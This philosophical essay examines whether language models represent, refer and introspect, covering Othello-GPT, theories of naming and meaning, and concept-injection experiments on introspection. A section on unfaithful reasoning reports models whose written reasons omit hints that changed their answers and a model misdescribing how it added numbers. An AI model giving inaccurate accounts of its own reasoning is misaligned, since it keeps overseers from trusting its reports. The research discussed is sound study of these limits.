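In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tested whether different models learn the same map by training seven language models, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello moves. The models reached up to 99% accuracy in what the researchers call unsupervised grounding, and they learned very similar features of the board. This makes it much less likely that the original result was a peculiarity of one network. But the models learned from Othello moves, so the result doesn't show how well a chatbot trained on ordinary text maps anything else.

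In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a more ambitious idea, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They compared models by checking whether inputs that were close together in one model's activations were also close together in another's. Larger and better models matched more closely, even when one handled text and the other images. Huh and colleagues suggested that the models were converging because they all approximate a single underlying reality.

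In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) use Fodor's disjunction problem to make perhaps the most serious objection to this kind of argument. Even if two models arrange their activations in the same way, this doesn't determine what either arrangement is about, or distinguish a correct state from an error. To support a claim about content, researchers would have to identify the states that carry it, show what those states do inside the model, and explain how they contribute to success and failure at a task.

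Landau and Keren also report a 2026 study by Gröger and colleagues, which found a problem in the original comparisons. Larger models' activations are more likely to look similar by chance. When Gröger and colleagues controlled for this, many of the reported similarities disappeared, though some local ones remained. Large models may therefore represent the same things as close neighbours without sharing an overall map.

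Other evidence also suggests that internal maps can be patchy. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested models on games, navigation and logic puzzles, where exact rules determine what can come next. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, these models could do well on existing tests even though their internal maps varied in coherence. Other researchers found that a model that had learned "A is B" might fail to produce "B is A".

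The maps may still be representations, since people's maps are patchy too. Someone may know every street near her home but be very confused about how the districts of her city fit together. But the patchiness does mean that a probe's success in one range of cases is weak evidence of what a model represents in another. Landau and Keren's objection is also stronger against the comparisons between models than against Othello-GPT, for which researchers identified particular states and showed what they do.

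### Tasks that involve the world

Harding's method evaluates a representation relative to a task that she deliberately chooses, so we can't use it to determine whether a model would represent anything if nobody interpreted its behaviour. The symbol grounding problem is the question of how a system's symbols could have meaning for the system itself.

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière took up this problem for language models in 2023. As Harding explains their view, the relations among a model's internal states can't by themselves make those states refer to things outside the model; the model's task must also involve the world. They suggest that training after next-token prediction can provide such a task.

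Next-token training doesn't reward truth directly, but if human raters later reward the model for stating an oak's true age, success depends partly on the oak. A state that helps the model give the right age could then acquire the function of tracking that age. This works only to the extent that the raters know the truth and reward it rather than a confident tone. Tasks in which a program has to run or a measurement has to come out right connect success to the facts more directly.

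Othello-GPT received no such further training. If a task must involve something beyond tokens, it is unclear whether predicting legal moves qualifies. The moves are tokens, but the rules of Othello determine which are legal, and those rules don't depend on how anyone interprets the network. So Othello-GPT, which has the clearest internal map, may be less connected to the physical world than a chatbot whose maps researchers understand much less well.

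### Sellars's robot

In his 1960 essay "Being and Being Known", Wilfrid Sellars imagines a humanoid robot with a much closer connection to its surroundings. The robot sends out high-frequency radiation and registers how its surroundings reflect it. It wanders about, records its "observations" on a tape, adds "inferences" to them and uses the result to guide its "conduct". Over time it adjusts better to its environment. The quotation marks are Sellars's. He says we would credit the robot with finding out facts "if we permitted ourselves to talk about it in human terms". *A cybernetic theory of persons* (Sachs, 2022) discusses the essay in detail.

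An engineer could describe what happens without such terms. The contents of the tape come to correspond to the robot's surroundings, much as the grooves of a vinyl record correspond to the music. Sellars calls this correspondence picturing. It is a relation between two things in nature, the tape and the environment, and it can be more or less accurate. Sellars insists that we can't separate it from the mechanical and electronic processes that write and use the tape.

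Sellars distinguishes picturing from signifying, as when we say that a word means red or that a thought is about a stone. On his view, such statements classify the word or thought by its role, rather than describing a further relation between a mind and the world. He thought that philosophers since Plato and Aristotle had confused picturing with signifying by looking for a single relation that would account for both.

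Othello-GPT's activations picture the state of a game fairly well, and the edits showed that this correspondence helps produce the model's predictions. But Sachs interprets picturing as depending on feedback. The robot moves, its surroundings look different, and it updates the tape. Othello-GPT had a kind of feedback during training, when its errors changed its parameters. After training, its predictions don't alter any game unless somebody plays them, so it is somewhere between the robot and the vinyl record. A current model that edits a file, runs the program and reads the error message is closer to the robot, because its own actions change what it processes next.

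### Maps without judgments

Sellars's distinction allows a middle position between treating Othello-GPT as a mere collection of correlations and crediting it with thoughts about Othello. The network's internal states map the game, and the map can be wrong, but none of these states is a judgment, in Kant's sense, that D5 is white. Othello-GPT's vocabulary consists only of sixty moves, so it can't deny that D5 is white, suppose for the sake of argument that it is, or suggest that whoever recorded the game made a mistake.

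A later layer restored the colour that the researchers had edited, but this need not mean that the network corrected a mistake. The later layers could draw on the earlier moves, so they could arrive at the original colour without detecting an error. When the researchers repeated the edit, the new colour persisted, and the network's predictions followed it. A person who had worked out that D5 was black and then became convinced it was white could at least wonder what had changed her mind.

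A defender of teleosemantics may think the middle position concedes everything that matters. On this view, the encoding of D5 has content if it can be incorrect by the standard of its own function, whether or not the network judges anything. Sellars would object to the word "content" here, because he thinks only signifying makes a state about anything. This is partly a disagreement about words. If a state's content is whatever determines when it is correct, then Othello-GPT's map has some content, and the case for it is good by Harding's criteria. The frog's detector could have this kind of content too.

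The position is harder to apply to a chatbot, which can output "D5 is white", deny it and give reasons for either claim. A chatbot may have both an internal map of the board and sentences that play many of the right roles in reasoning, but either can exist without the other. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by one method but said it had used another. Similarly, a chatbot might use an accurate map to predict good moves but base its statements about D5 on what people usually write about Othello. Researchers could test for this by changing the owner of D5 in the model's internal map and checking whether its statements about D5 changed along with its moves.

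Sachs suggests that signifying, which requires more than a map, is coordination between several systems that each picture the world. Two copies of Othello-GPT could play a full game against each other, each with a map of the same board. But they could exchange only moves, so if their maps disagreed about square D5, neither copy could signal that the other's map was wrong.

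## Whether a chatbot's "Aristotle" refers to Aristotle

Othello-GPT can output only moves, but a chatbot can output sentences that contain people's names. If a student asks who taught Alexander the Great and a chatbot outputs "Aristotle taught Alexander", the student will assume that "Aristotle" refers to the Greek philosopher. Whether it does is a separate question from whether any of the chatbot's activations are about him. When a photocopier copies a page about Aristotle, the words on the copy refer to him, although no state of the photocopier is about anyone.

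Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, argues that philosophers have mostly applied the wrong theories to language models. They have used theories of how mental states get their content, but people wonder about chatbots because of the words chatbots produce. Grindrod thinks a chatbot's words can meet the conditions of a good theory of language even if nothing inside the chatbot meets those of a theory of mental content.

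### Names passed from speaker to speaker

Philosophers once thought that a name refers through descriptions. On John Searle's version, "Aristotle" refers to whoever fits enough of a set of descriptions, such as the teacher of Alexander and the most famous philosopher from Stagira. Saul Kripke replied that someone whose only belief about Einstein is that he invented the atomic bomb can still refer to Einstein, and says something false about him when stating that belief.

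On Kripke's alternative picture, somebody names a baby, and the name then passes from one user to the next. Such a chain connects a student's "Aristotle" to a boy in Stagira through scribes, translators and teachers. Kripke added that each new user must intend to use the name for the same thing as the person they got it from. If someone hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark, the new use does not refer to the emperor.

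Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued in 2024 that a language model may be able to join such a chain. They imagine that Luke reads an article that says only that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete, which Gödel in fact proved. Luke has never met Peano and knows nothing true about him, yet when he repeats the sentence he says something false about Peano. A model's words may therefore refer to things the model has never experienced. It also doesn't matter that the model receives only text, because the words in the text already have histories that connect them to things.

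They also use Hilary Putnam's example of Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but is a different chemical, XYZ. "Water" refers to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, even among speakers who know no chemistry, because the two communities have used the word for different liquids.

In *Language Models and Externalism*, Ostertag (2025) replies that a word's history cannot settle its reference by itself. The history of our word "water" involves H₂O and not XYZ, which helps to explain why the word doesn't refer to XYZ. But that history involves oxygen just as much as H₂O, so it can't explain why "water" doesn't refer to oxygen. Speakers defer to chemists, who don't call pure oxygen "water", but chemists use the word differently in different experiments, and something has to determine which uses count.

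This is a good objection to the view that history alone determines what a name refers to, but it is less damaging to the claim about chatbots, because a newcomer to a name doesn't have to settle what it refers to. Greek speakers settled long ago that "Aristotle" named the man and not his father, whose history is just as closely connected to the name. Ostertag's other point is more serious for a chatbot. Kripke required an intention at every link in the chain that passes a name from speaker to speaker, and Mandelkern and Linzen admit that they have no clear argument that models can have one. Ostertag accepts that a model's words could refer if it had such intentions or if reference didn't require them, but doubts that either condition holds.

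Newcomers to a name seem to need to meet some condition to refer with it. Otherwise a parrot that had learned to squawk "Aristotle taught Alexander" would be referring to Aristotle. Steffen Koch suggests that a model's design plays the role that intention plays in people, because training makes the model apply words as its training text does.

### Producers and consumers

Grindrod finds a more demanding condition in the work of Gareth Evans. For Evans, a naming practice is a body of information, some of it possibly false, that a community maintains and associates with the bearer of a name. Producers can recognise the bearer and add information from their own dealings with him, as Alexander could with Aristotle. Consumers rely on the information that producers have contributed. Everybody alive today is a consumer of "Aristotle", but consumers still use the name in the full sense.

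On this view a chatbot is a consumer too. It can say where Aristotle was born, rephrase the answer and add to it, so it has evidently stored much of the information that belongs to the practice. Grindrod also cites tests in which even early models like BERT and GPT-2, without special training, did fairly well at recognising that "Barbara" names a person and "the NHS" an organisation. The parrot has stored no such information, so Evans's condition excludes it.

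Grindrod likes the result that language models can only be consumers, because it preserves something of the sceptic's view that they lack direct contact with things. However, this doesn't distinguish a chatbot from a student when the name is "Aristotle", since she can't meet him either. It does distinguish them when the name belongs to someone the student can meet, such as a new neighbour. But the limit is weaker for current systems, because a model that watches a camera could learn a visitor's name and report when the visitor comes back.

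Evans thought that a speaker must intend to take part in a particular naming practice, and Grindrod drops this requirement. Evans wanted it mainly for names with more than one bearer. For example, "Aristotle taught Alexander" could be about the philosopher and Alexander the Great, or about the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis and his son Alexander. Grindrod suggests that later events, such as how the conversation continues, might determine which Aristotle a chatbot's sentence was about. Oddly, the sentence might then be neither true nor false until somebody replied. In most cases, though, the student's question would already determine which Aristotle the sentence was about.

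### What the words are for

Ruth Millikan's theory of language requires even less of a speaker. People keep reproducing a word because speakers and hearers both benefit from the response it usually produces. A statement's function, for example, is to give hearers true beliefs. It performs this function when it corresponds to how things are, much as a bee's dance corresponds to where the nectar is. A particular use of a word gets its function from earlier uses, not from anything in the speaker's mind.

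Grindrod applies this to Putnam's example of an ant that happens to trace a sentence in the sand. The ant's line resembles the words by coincidence, so it has none of their functions. A chatbot outputs "Aristotle" because people have used the name for certain purposes, and because training made the model sensitive to what led them to use it. Grindrod contrasts this with a program that chooses each word based only on the previous one. He thinks such a program captures too little about why people used the words.

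Millikan's theory may not support this contrast. The simple program also outputs words because people used them, and a photocopier reproduces them without analysing anything. If descent from earlier uses is what matters, the words on a photocopy keep their functions. The theory therefore explains fairly well how a chatbot's words could have meaning, but it explains little about the chatbot.

Grindrod doesn't think that teleosemantics gives content to the model's internal states, because a model trained on an invented language whose words referred to nothing would predict that language just as well. He also finds it odd that a relatively marginal stage of training, such as learning from human ratings, could determine whether a model has content. It was reasonable to call such training marginal for GPT-3, but developers now train models far more heavily on tasks with checkable answers. The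 invented language also doesn't show much about models trained on real text, since a frog's fly detector could fire in a laboratory that had never contained a fly.

### Whether somebody has to mean it

The opposite view is that a chatbot's sentence means nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produced them had certain intentions, and that language models can't have such intentions.

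Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main example is "A bat is stuck in the window". Suppose Sita says this after seeing a cricket bat stuck there and mistaking it for the animal. Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, and they naturally take her to mean the cricket bat. Most people would still judge that what she said was false, so her intention seems to determine what "bat" meant. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point to all words. Any string of letters could have meant something else in some possible language, so a speaker has to connect herself to the conventions of one particular language.

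They don't require a speaker to think about conventions. An implicit intention is enough, and Sita has one if her thought about the animal explains why she says "bat". They give several reasons why a language model lacks even this:

- Its tokens need not match units of meaning.
- It represents "bat" by the same vector whether the word stands for the animal or the club.
- The same kind of network could process protein sequences, and nothing tells it that it is processing language.
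- Its training rewards only predicting tokens.

The point about vectors holds only until self-attention adjusts them to the surrounding text. "Aristotle" would then have different activations in a conversation about the Lyceum than in one about oil tankers. If those activations explain why the chatbot goes on to mention Alexander the Great rather than Alexander Onassis, they do part of what an implicit intention does. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would answer that the activations themselves could stand for anything. But their argument then depends on whether a model's internal states have content, and the Othello-GPT experiments are some evidence that such states can.

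Those who deny that a chatbot's words have meaning still have to explain why chatbots seem to give people information. They say that readers pretend a competent speaker produced the words, and so give them an "ersatz" meaning. A reader who sees "A bat is a mammal and can fly" takes "bat" to mean the animal because the sentence would otherwise be silly. On this view, a chatbot that outputs "Aristotle taught Julius Caesar" hasn't said anything false. This is hard to accept, since historians would reject the sentence on the same grounds wherever it appeared.

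Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare a language model's output to photocopies, which keep the meaning of the original even though the copier has no intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree about photocopies but point out that a language model doesn't reproduce whole texts. They imagine a community that writes exactly the sentences English speakers write but means very different things by them. A model trained on that community's writing would have the same parameters and outputs as one trained on English, so they conclude that models aren't sensitive to meaning. Mandelkern and Linzen could accept the case and reply that, as in Twin Earth, the two models' words would mean different things because the two communities use them differently.

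### The designers' intentions

Another view is that the intentions that matter are those of the people who built the model. According to *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, a thermostat that displays "The temperature is 70.3 F" displays a truth, although it intends nothing, because its makers designed it to do so. Similarly, ChatGPT's sentences are true or false because its developers succeeded in building something that gives relevant answers. On this view, a duplicate of the model that arose by accident, like Swampman, would not state truths.

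The paper rejects Koch's claim that models join Kripke's chains of reference. It argues that training uses people's posts only as data about which words follow which, as someone might count how often "and" occurs in philosophy books. It bases this partly on ChatGPT's own account of how it works, but that account mostly repeats published descriptions of training, which don't settle whether learning from word sequences breaks a chain.

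Another of its examples seems to support Koch. A bank sends automatic messages addressed to "SAMUEL" to a father and son who share that name. Each message refers to one of them, though nobody at the bank has either in mind. But each man meant himself when he filled in the bank's form, and the bank's software passed on his use of the name. Similarly, the people who wrote about Aristotle in a model's training text had him in mind. The developers may never have thought about most of the names their model outputs, so their general intention works only by relying on how other people use those names.

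### The Chinese Room

In 1980, Searle argued against machine understanding by imagining a man in a closed room who knows no Chinese. People outside pass him questions written in Chinese. He recognizes the characters only by their shapes and uses a rule book in English to work out which ones to pass back. The answers are so good that the people outside believe a Chinese speaker is in the room. Searle argues that the man does everything a computer does when it runs a program, yet understands nothing. Searle concludes that running a program isn't enough for intentionality, and that only the people outside give the symbols a meaning.

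The best-known objection, the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book and the slips of paper. Nobody expects a single neuron to understand Chinese, and perhaps the whole system understands it even though the man does not. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand a word of Chinese. Defenders respond that he would be running a second system in his head, and that his failure to understand Chinese is no evidence about what that system understands. This response seems sound, but it shows only that Searle hasn't ruled out understanding in the system.

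Suppose the man in Searle's Chinese room passes out a slip with the Chinese characters for "Aristotle taught Alexander". The name on the slip refers to Aristotle because Chinese speakers have long used it for him, and a reader who took it to mean Aristotle Onassis would have misread it. Its meaning therefore doesn't depend on how each reader chooses to interpret it. It doesn't depend on the man either, and it gives us no reason to think that he or the room has a thought about Aristotle.

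### Disagreements about models and about meaning

In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) identifies five positions in this debate:

| Position | What a model's words have | What makes them refer |
|---|---|---|
| All syntax | No meaning | Nothing |
| Inference only | A role in inference, but no reference | Nothing |
| Mapping | Both | A match between the model's internal structure and the world |
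| Chains | Both | The history of the words' use |
| Chatbots only | A role in inference, and reference only after training on people's feedback | Interaction with people |

The first two positions disagree partly about how much of their training text models memorise. A model that had only memorised its text would have learned no inferences. Søgaard replies that models are too small to memorise more than a fraction of their training text. A model that has to complete "Look in thy mirror and tell the face thou" and has not memorised Shakespeare's line must infer what would fit. Most of the remaining disagreement is about what to call syntax.

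Evidence about models also bears on whether internal maps can make words refer. Models arrange words in different languages so similarly that researchers have built bilingual dictionaries by lining up the arrangements, without using any translations. But this connects "Aristotle" with the Greek word "Aristotelis", not with the man. A theory of meaning would have to settle whether matching structures are ever enough for reference.

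The last two positions disagree almost entirely about theory. Søgaard imagines a model so good at conversation that training on feedback changes none of its parameters. On the view he opposes, the further trained copy's words would refer and the original's would not, even though the two models are identical. He finds this absurd. Anyone who accepts the Twin Earth example already accepts that two identical speakers can refer to different things, though it is stranger for a process that changed nothing to matter.

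Søgaard also objects that chains make understanding too easy, since a model that had learned only that capital letters follow full stops would count as understanding. This is a good reason not to infer understanding from reference, but the model's words might still refer. His own sixth position combines maps and chains, with maps more natural for colour words and chains for names. *On the referential capacity of language models*, by Baggio and Murphy, responds directly to Mandelkern and Linzen, and Søgaard reads it as accepting chains for some kinds of word but not as a general account. The case for inheritance is therefore strongest for names like "Aristotle".

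### What inheritance gives a chatbot

The best conclusion is that the chatbot's "Aristotle" refers to Aristotle and its sentence is true. The chatbot may have used the name, as a student does, or only reproduced it, depending on whether using a name requires an intention. On Evans's account without that requirement, the chatbot has used the name. Either way, the name's reference shows that the words mean something in English, but it isn't enough for original intentionality, because words on a photocopy can also refer by inheritance.

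But inheritance doesn't rule out original intentionality. The student got all her thoughts about Aristotle from other people's words, yet nobody has to interpret her for those thoughts to be about him. A state inside a chatbot might likewise have come from people's texts and now have the function of tracking facts about Aristotle. Researchers could test for this by changing which Aristotle the model encodes and checking whether its answers change to match, as they did with the board state in Othello-GPT.

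## What language models can report about their own states

A chatbot can output "I think Aristotle taught Alexander" as easily as "Aristotle taught Alexander", because people often write "I think" and a model can learn from their text where the phrase usually appears. The words alone are therefore no evidence of apperception, the ability to recognise a thought as one's own and reconsider it.

Two different abilities would go beyond merely saying "I think". One is self-monitoring, or reporting an internal state accurately because one is in it. A phone does this when it displays a low-battery warning. The other is holding a judgment on grounds that one can recognise as grounds. A student may judge, on Plutarch's authority, that Aristotle taught Alexander, and she would think again if she learned that the passage was a forgery. She might still be poor at self-monitoring, since a film she saw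 as a child and has forgotten may be what first convinced her.

### Asking a model about an injected concept

Researchers can't test self-monitoring just by asking a model about itself, because its training text is full of people describing their thoughts. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic therefore added known concepts to models' activations and checked whether the models' reports changed.

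Lindsey got a vector for "bread", for example, by recording a model's activations in response to "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average activations for other words. He told the model that researchers might inject "thoughts" into its activations, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. He added a vector in some trials and changed nothing in others.

A report had to meet four conditions to count as introspective:

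- It had to be accurate.
- It had to depend causally on the state it described, which Lindsey calls grounding.
- The dependence had to be internal, so a model couldn't pass by reading its own earlier output and finding that it kept mentioning bread.
- The model had to represent the fact that it was in the state, and not merely become more likely to output "bread".

Lindsey had no direct test of the last condition. He sought indirect evidence by counting a trial as a success only if the model claimed to detect something before mentioning the concept.

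Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models, succeeded in only about 20% of trials, even when Lindsey used the best injection strength and layer. Anthropic's publicly released models never claimed to detect anything in 100 trials without an injected vector, so the successes are hard to explain as lucky guesses.

Lindsey tested explanations other than introspection. The vectors might have made the model more likely to answer yes to any question, but they didn't increase yes answers to unrelated ones. The model might also have claimed a detection because doing so let it mention bread, but it still reported detections in 9 of 50 trials when Lindsey let it talk about any concept if it detected nothing. The model did much worse when the question didn't tell it what to look for. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", 2 of 50 trials suggested introspection.

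Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to Kant's idea of recognising a representation as one's own. He asked a model which word came to mind when it read a sentence, but wrote the answer himself, for example "bread" after an unrelated sentence. When he asked whether the model had meant to say that, it usually answered that the word was an accident. If he added the vector for "bread" to the activations from before the answer, the model more often accepted the word as intentional, although Lindsey had chosen it, and made up a reason why bread had come to mind. Adding the vector after the answer had no similar effect. The model's reply therefore depended on its earlier activations, and not only on whether "bread" suited the sentence.

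### Replications and criticism

Mahowald (2026) replicated the main experiment in large open-source models and found that they could detect that something was unusual but could not reliably identify the injected concept. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". Macar, Yang and colleagues report in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) that open-weights models detected injections at moderate rates, with no false alarms, across many different prompts. They also found that detecting an injection and identifying it depend on largely separate mechanisms.

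The models may detect that something is wrong without representing what it is, as a smoke alarm does. If so, they fall well short of recognising a thought as their own, because that requires knowing which thought it is. Singh and colleagues made a version of this criticism in 2026, arguing that generic anomaly detection could explain the results. In 2025, Hahami and colleagues found that yes-or-no questions can mislead researchers, because an injection partly pushes a model towards answering "yes".

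Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, designed a task to avoid these problems. A model receives ten labelled words. The researchers add a concept vector at one of them or change nothing, and the model has to give the label of the affected word or answer "none". They score only the first token of the answer, so the model can't get any help from its own output. These are the averages over six ways of labelling the words:

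| Model | Named the right word (guessing would give 10%) | Answered "none" when nothing had changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

The results are good evidence of a causal link between an internal change and a report of where it happened. Random vectors of the same size didn't produce accurate reports, so the models weren't responding only to the size of the change. But the researchers selected the 300 concepts on which each model did best in earlier trials, so the scores probably overstate how well the model would do with an arbitrary concept. False alarms were also much more common than in Lindsey's study. Llama gave false alarms in 87% of unchanged trials when its labels were digits in random order.

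Zou and colleagues then looked for the attention heads responsible for these reports. Attention heads are the parts of self-attention that move information between positions. A group of 32 heads influenced whether a model reported any change, and one or two heads in a later layer influenced which position it named. When the researchers directed those later heads to the wrong word, the models often named that word. A report about an internal state, like a statement about a tree, can therefore be false in a way that researchers can produce and explain.

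### What a model has available to report

These experiments used interventions that models never encounter in training. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic asked more broadly which of its states a model can report at all. They borrowed the idea of a global workspace from neuroscience. According to that theory, only a small part of what a brain processes becomes available to many of its systems at once, including those that control speech.

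Their method, the Jacobian lens, starts from the average effect of an activation on the model's final layer:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation vector at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the last layer's activation vector at the same token or a later one. The average covers a thousand passages of text. The researchers use $J_\ell$ to calculate a direction for each token in the model's vocabulary. Moving the activations in the direction for "soccer" makes the model more likely to output "soccer", now or later.

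When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, the lens showed "soccer" just before the model gave that answer. When they replaced the "soccer" direction with the "rugby" direction, the model answered "Rugby". In a larger test with many categories, such replacements put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

They then split ordinary concept vectors, like those in Lindsey's study, into the part that the lens could express and the rest. The first part accounted for only 6–7% of a typical vector's variance, but exchanging it succeeded in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the rest. Most of what a model represents about a concept therefore seems to have little direct influence on what it reports.

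In one version of the injected-thought experiment, the researchers began the model's answer with a claim to have detected a thought, and the model then named the injected concept in most trials. With the same opening but no injection, the most likely next word was "elephant". The model's success in naming the injected concept is therefore weaker evidence of self-monitoring than it seems, because the experiment tested which concept the model would name, not whether it could detect an injection.

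An experiment on verb tense shows how a model can use information without making it available for report. When asked to predict the next word of a story set in the past, the model chose one that fitted the tense, but "past" didn't appear in the lens. When the model was instead asked when the events happened, "past" appeared as it read the same story. A similar gap between using information and being able to report it might explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a false account of how it added numbers. According to Anthropic's summary, when researchers blocked the reportable representations, Claude could still hold an ordinary conversation but lost its more complex kinds of reasoning.

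Gurnee and colleagues also trained a model to state ethical principles if somebody interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, and removing the representations the training had added largely reversed the improvement. This suggests that the states behind the model's reports also guide its behaviour, though it doesn't show that the model recognised the principles as reasons.

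Dehaene and Naccache helped develop the theory that inspired the research. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they write that the research changed partly in response to their questions. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model and concludes that the work leaves open whether Claude has subjective experiences. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on that.

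### Reasons that leave out the cause

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text is not always an accurate report of how they reached the answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues tested this by giving models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A on new questions too, and wrote plausible arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern.

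Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test in 2025 on models trained to reason at length. They added a hint to a question, such as a note that a professor favoured a certain answer, and looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's did in 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so the rates may not hold for newer ones.

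When a model's written reasons omit a hint that its answer depended on, this shows that we can't rely on such reasons to learn what an answer depended on. The model may still have been able to report the hint, and may have left it out because its training rewarded persuasive arguments more than complete ones.

People can also be wrong about what influenced their choices. In a study that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published in 1977, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Forty per cent chose the pair on the far right and only 12% the pair on the far left. None of the shoppers mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly all denied that it had mattered.

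If apperception required people to know what caused their judgments, these shoppers would have lacked it. So human confabulation is a good reason not to demand perfect self-monitoring from a machine. It is a weaker reason to drop the demand that a thinker hold judgments on recognisable grounds. A shopper who praised the weave of her stockings was wrong about why she had chosen them, but she could still treat the weave as a reason, and might give up her judgment on learning that all four pairs had the same weave. Some people keep an opinion even after admitting that every reason they gave for it was bad. But Kant required only an ability, so occasional failures don't count against people, and they shouldn't count against a model either.

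### Whether an experiment could satisfy Pippin

A future model that identified every injected concept without false alarms would have a very reliable causal link between its states and its reports of them, but Pippin denies that apperception is a causal link. Lindsey's "grounding" condition doesn't meet this objection, because it requires only that a state cause the report, not that the model have grounds for a judgment.

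Kant drew a related distinction between apperception and inner sense, the capacity to be affected by one's own states, and he complained that psychologists confused the two. A model might find an injected concept in itself, as a person might find a tune stuck in her head. Judgment usually works differently. If someone asks the student whether she thinks Aristotle taught Alexander, she considers Aristotle, Alexander and how far to trust Plutarch, rather than searching her mind for a belief, and she makes the judgment in answering. Gareth Evans made this point about beliefs in general in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982).

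A more relevant experiment would compare a model's answers to "Did Aristotle teach Alexander?" and "Do you think that Aristotle taught Alexander?" Researchers could give the model a good reason to distrust Plutarch, a source for the claim, and check whether its confidence fell in both answers. They could then remove that reason from its activations and check whether its confidence returned in both. If this happened across many topics, it would be some evidence that the model's "I think" expresses its assessment of the evidence rather than a separate description learned from other people's writing.

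By the standard of Pippin's 1987 essay, this would still be only a fact about what leads to what. But every experiment on a person also yields facts of that kind. If no such fact can support the claim that a system judges, then we have no experimental evidence that people judge either, and the lack of such evidence for a model doesn't distinguish it from us. Under Pippin's weaker 1989 claim, these experiments can count as evidence.

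### Unity without a self

M. Beatrice Fazi argued in *The Computational Search for Unity* (2024) that language models perform a version of what Kant called synthesis, since they produce language by combining many representations into a whole. In a later defence, *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models*, she explains that this unity is "that of a structure, not of a self". The structure refers to itself, as words in a dictionary refer to other words, but nobody is reflecting on it. She says explicitly that she isn't crediting language models with self-awareness.

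For Kant, combining representations into a unity was connected with attributing them to oneself. Fazi's view separates the two, so a model could have her kind of unity and still fail every introspection experiment. Her view is therefore easier to support than the claim that models have apperception, but fewer conclusions follow from it. Evans's Apperception Engine already combined representations without attributing them to itself.

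Fazi also holds that a language model builds a world of its own instead of referring to ours. When a model invents a book, readers recognise an error, but within the model's world the output is true as long as it coheres with the model's other representations. This view makes it difficult to explain how a model could misrepresent anything outside itself. If its states can conflict only with one another, a model that consistently placed Aristotle in Rome would have made no mistake.

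Denson, in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, argues that we can recognise a model's invented books as errors only if we take it to be talking about the world we live in. The argument comes from Donald Davidson, who thought we could never identify something as a language if we couldn't translate any of it. Denson also suggests a different account of synthesis, in which a language model needs no "I think" and the shared world supplies the unity. The young Jean-Paul Sartre, drawing on Edmund Husserl, likewise held that experience doesn't need an "I" to unify it. As someone walks round a tree, its sides come together as one tree before she thinks about herself.

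Denson's account deals better with error. It also fits the way a chatbot's names can refer to people through other speakers' use of them. But his argument from interpretation is about what readers must assume, so by itself it gives the model's words derived content at most. The comparison with Sartre is also loose, since Sartre was describing conscious experience and Denson doesn't claim that language models are conscious. Fazi replies that computers work by manipulating representations, so an account of synthesis that leaves representation out can't explain what they do. (Denson sets representation aside only provisionally, and brings it back once he has argued for a shared world.)

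### Baker on the word "I"

Even if a model had a unified set of states and could report them accurately, it might not think of them as its own. Baker (1981), in *Why Computers Can't Act*, argues that machines lack the first-person perspective needed to do so. She imagines a millionaire, J. Johnson, who loses his memory and later reads in the newspaper that a millionaire of that name is missing. He comes to believe that J. Johnson is rich, but not that he himself is rich, because he doesn't know that he is J. Johnson.

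Baker concludes that no amount of information about someone who is in fact oneself is enough for a belief about oneself as oneself. Since no rules can derive such a belief from that information, she thinks nobody could program a computer to have a first-person perspective. She also thinks no behavioural test could establish that a computer had one, because we would have to describe the test without first-person terms, and Johnson's case shows that such descriptions leave something out.

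She adds that self-conscious people can't be wrong about whom they mean by "I". If Smith says "I have heartburn", she may actually be having a heart attack, but she can't be mistaken about whose pain she means. Baker contrasts Smith with a computer, Q, that describes itself correctly when a question uses its name but describes another computer, R, whenever it has to answer with "I". For Q, "I" is only another name, which it can apply to the wrong machine.

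This example shows that a machine can use "I" as a name, but not that every machine must. Suppose a chatbot with tools reads that process 4172 is about to shut down and carries on working. It saves its work only after finding out that it is running as process 4172. It already had the information about the shutdown, so that information alone can't explain the change. The natural explanation is that it now represents itself as the one about to shut down. Baker would say that this is no more a first-person belief than a refrigerator's defrosting itself is, but the chatbot changed its behavior because it learned which process it was, and a refrigerator's defrosting doesn't depend on learning anything like that.

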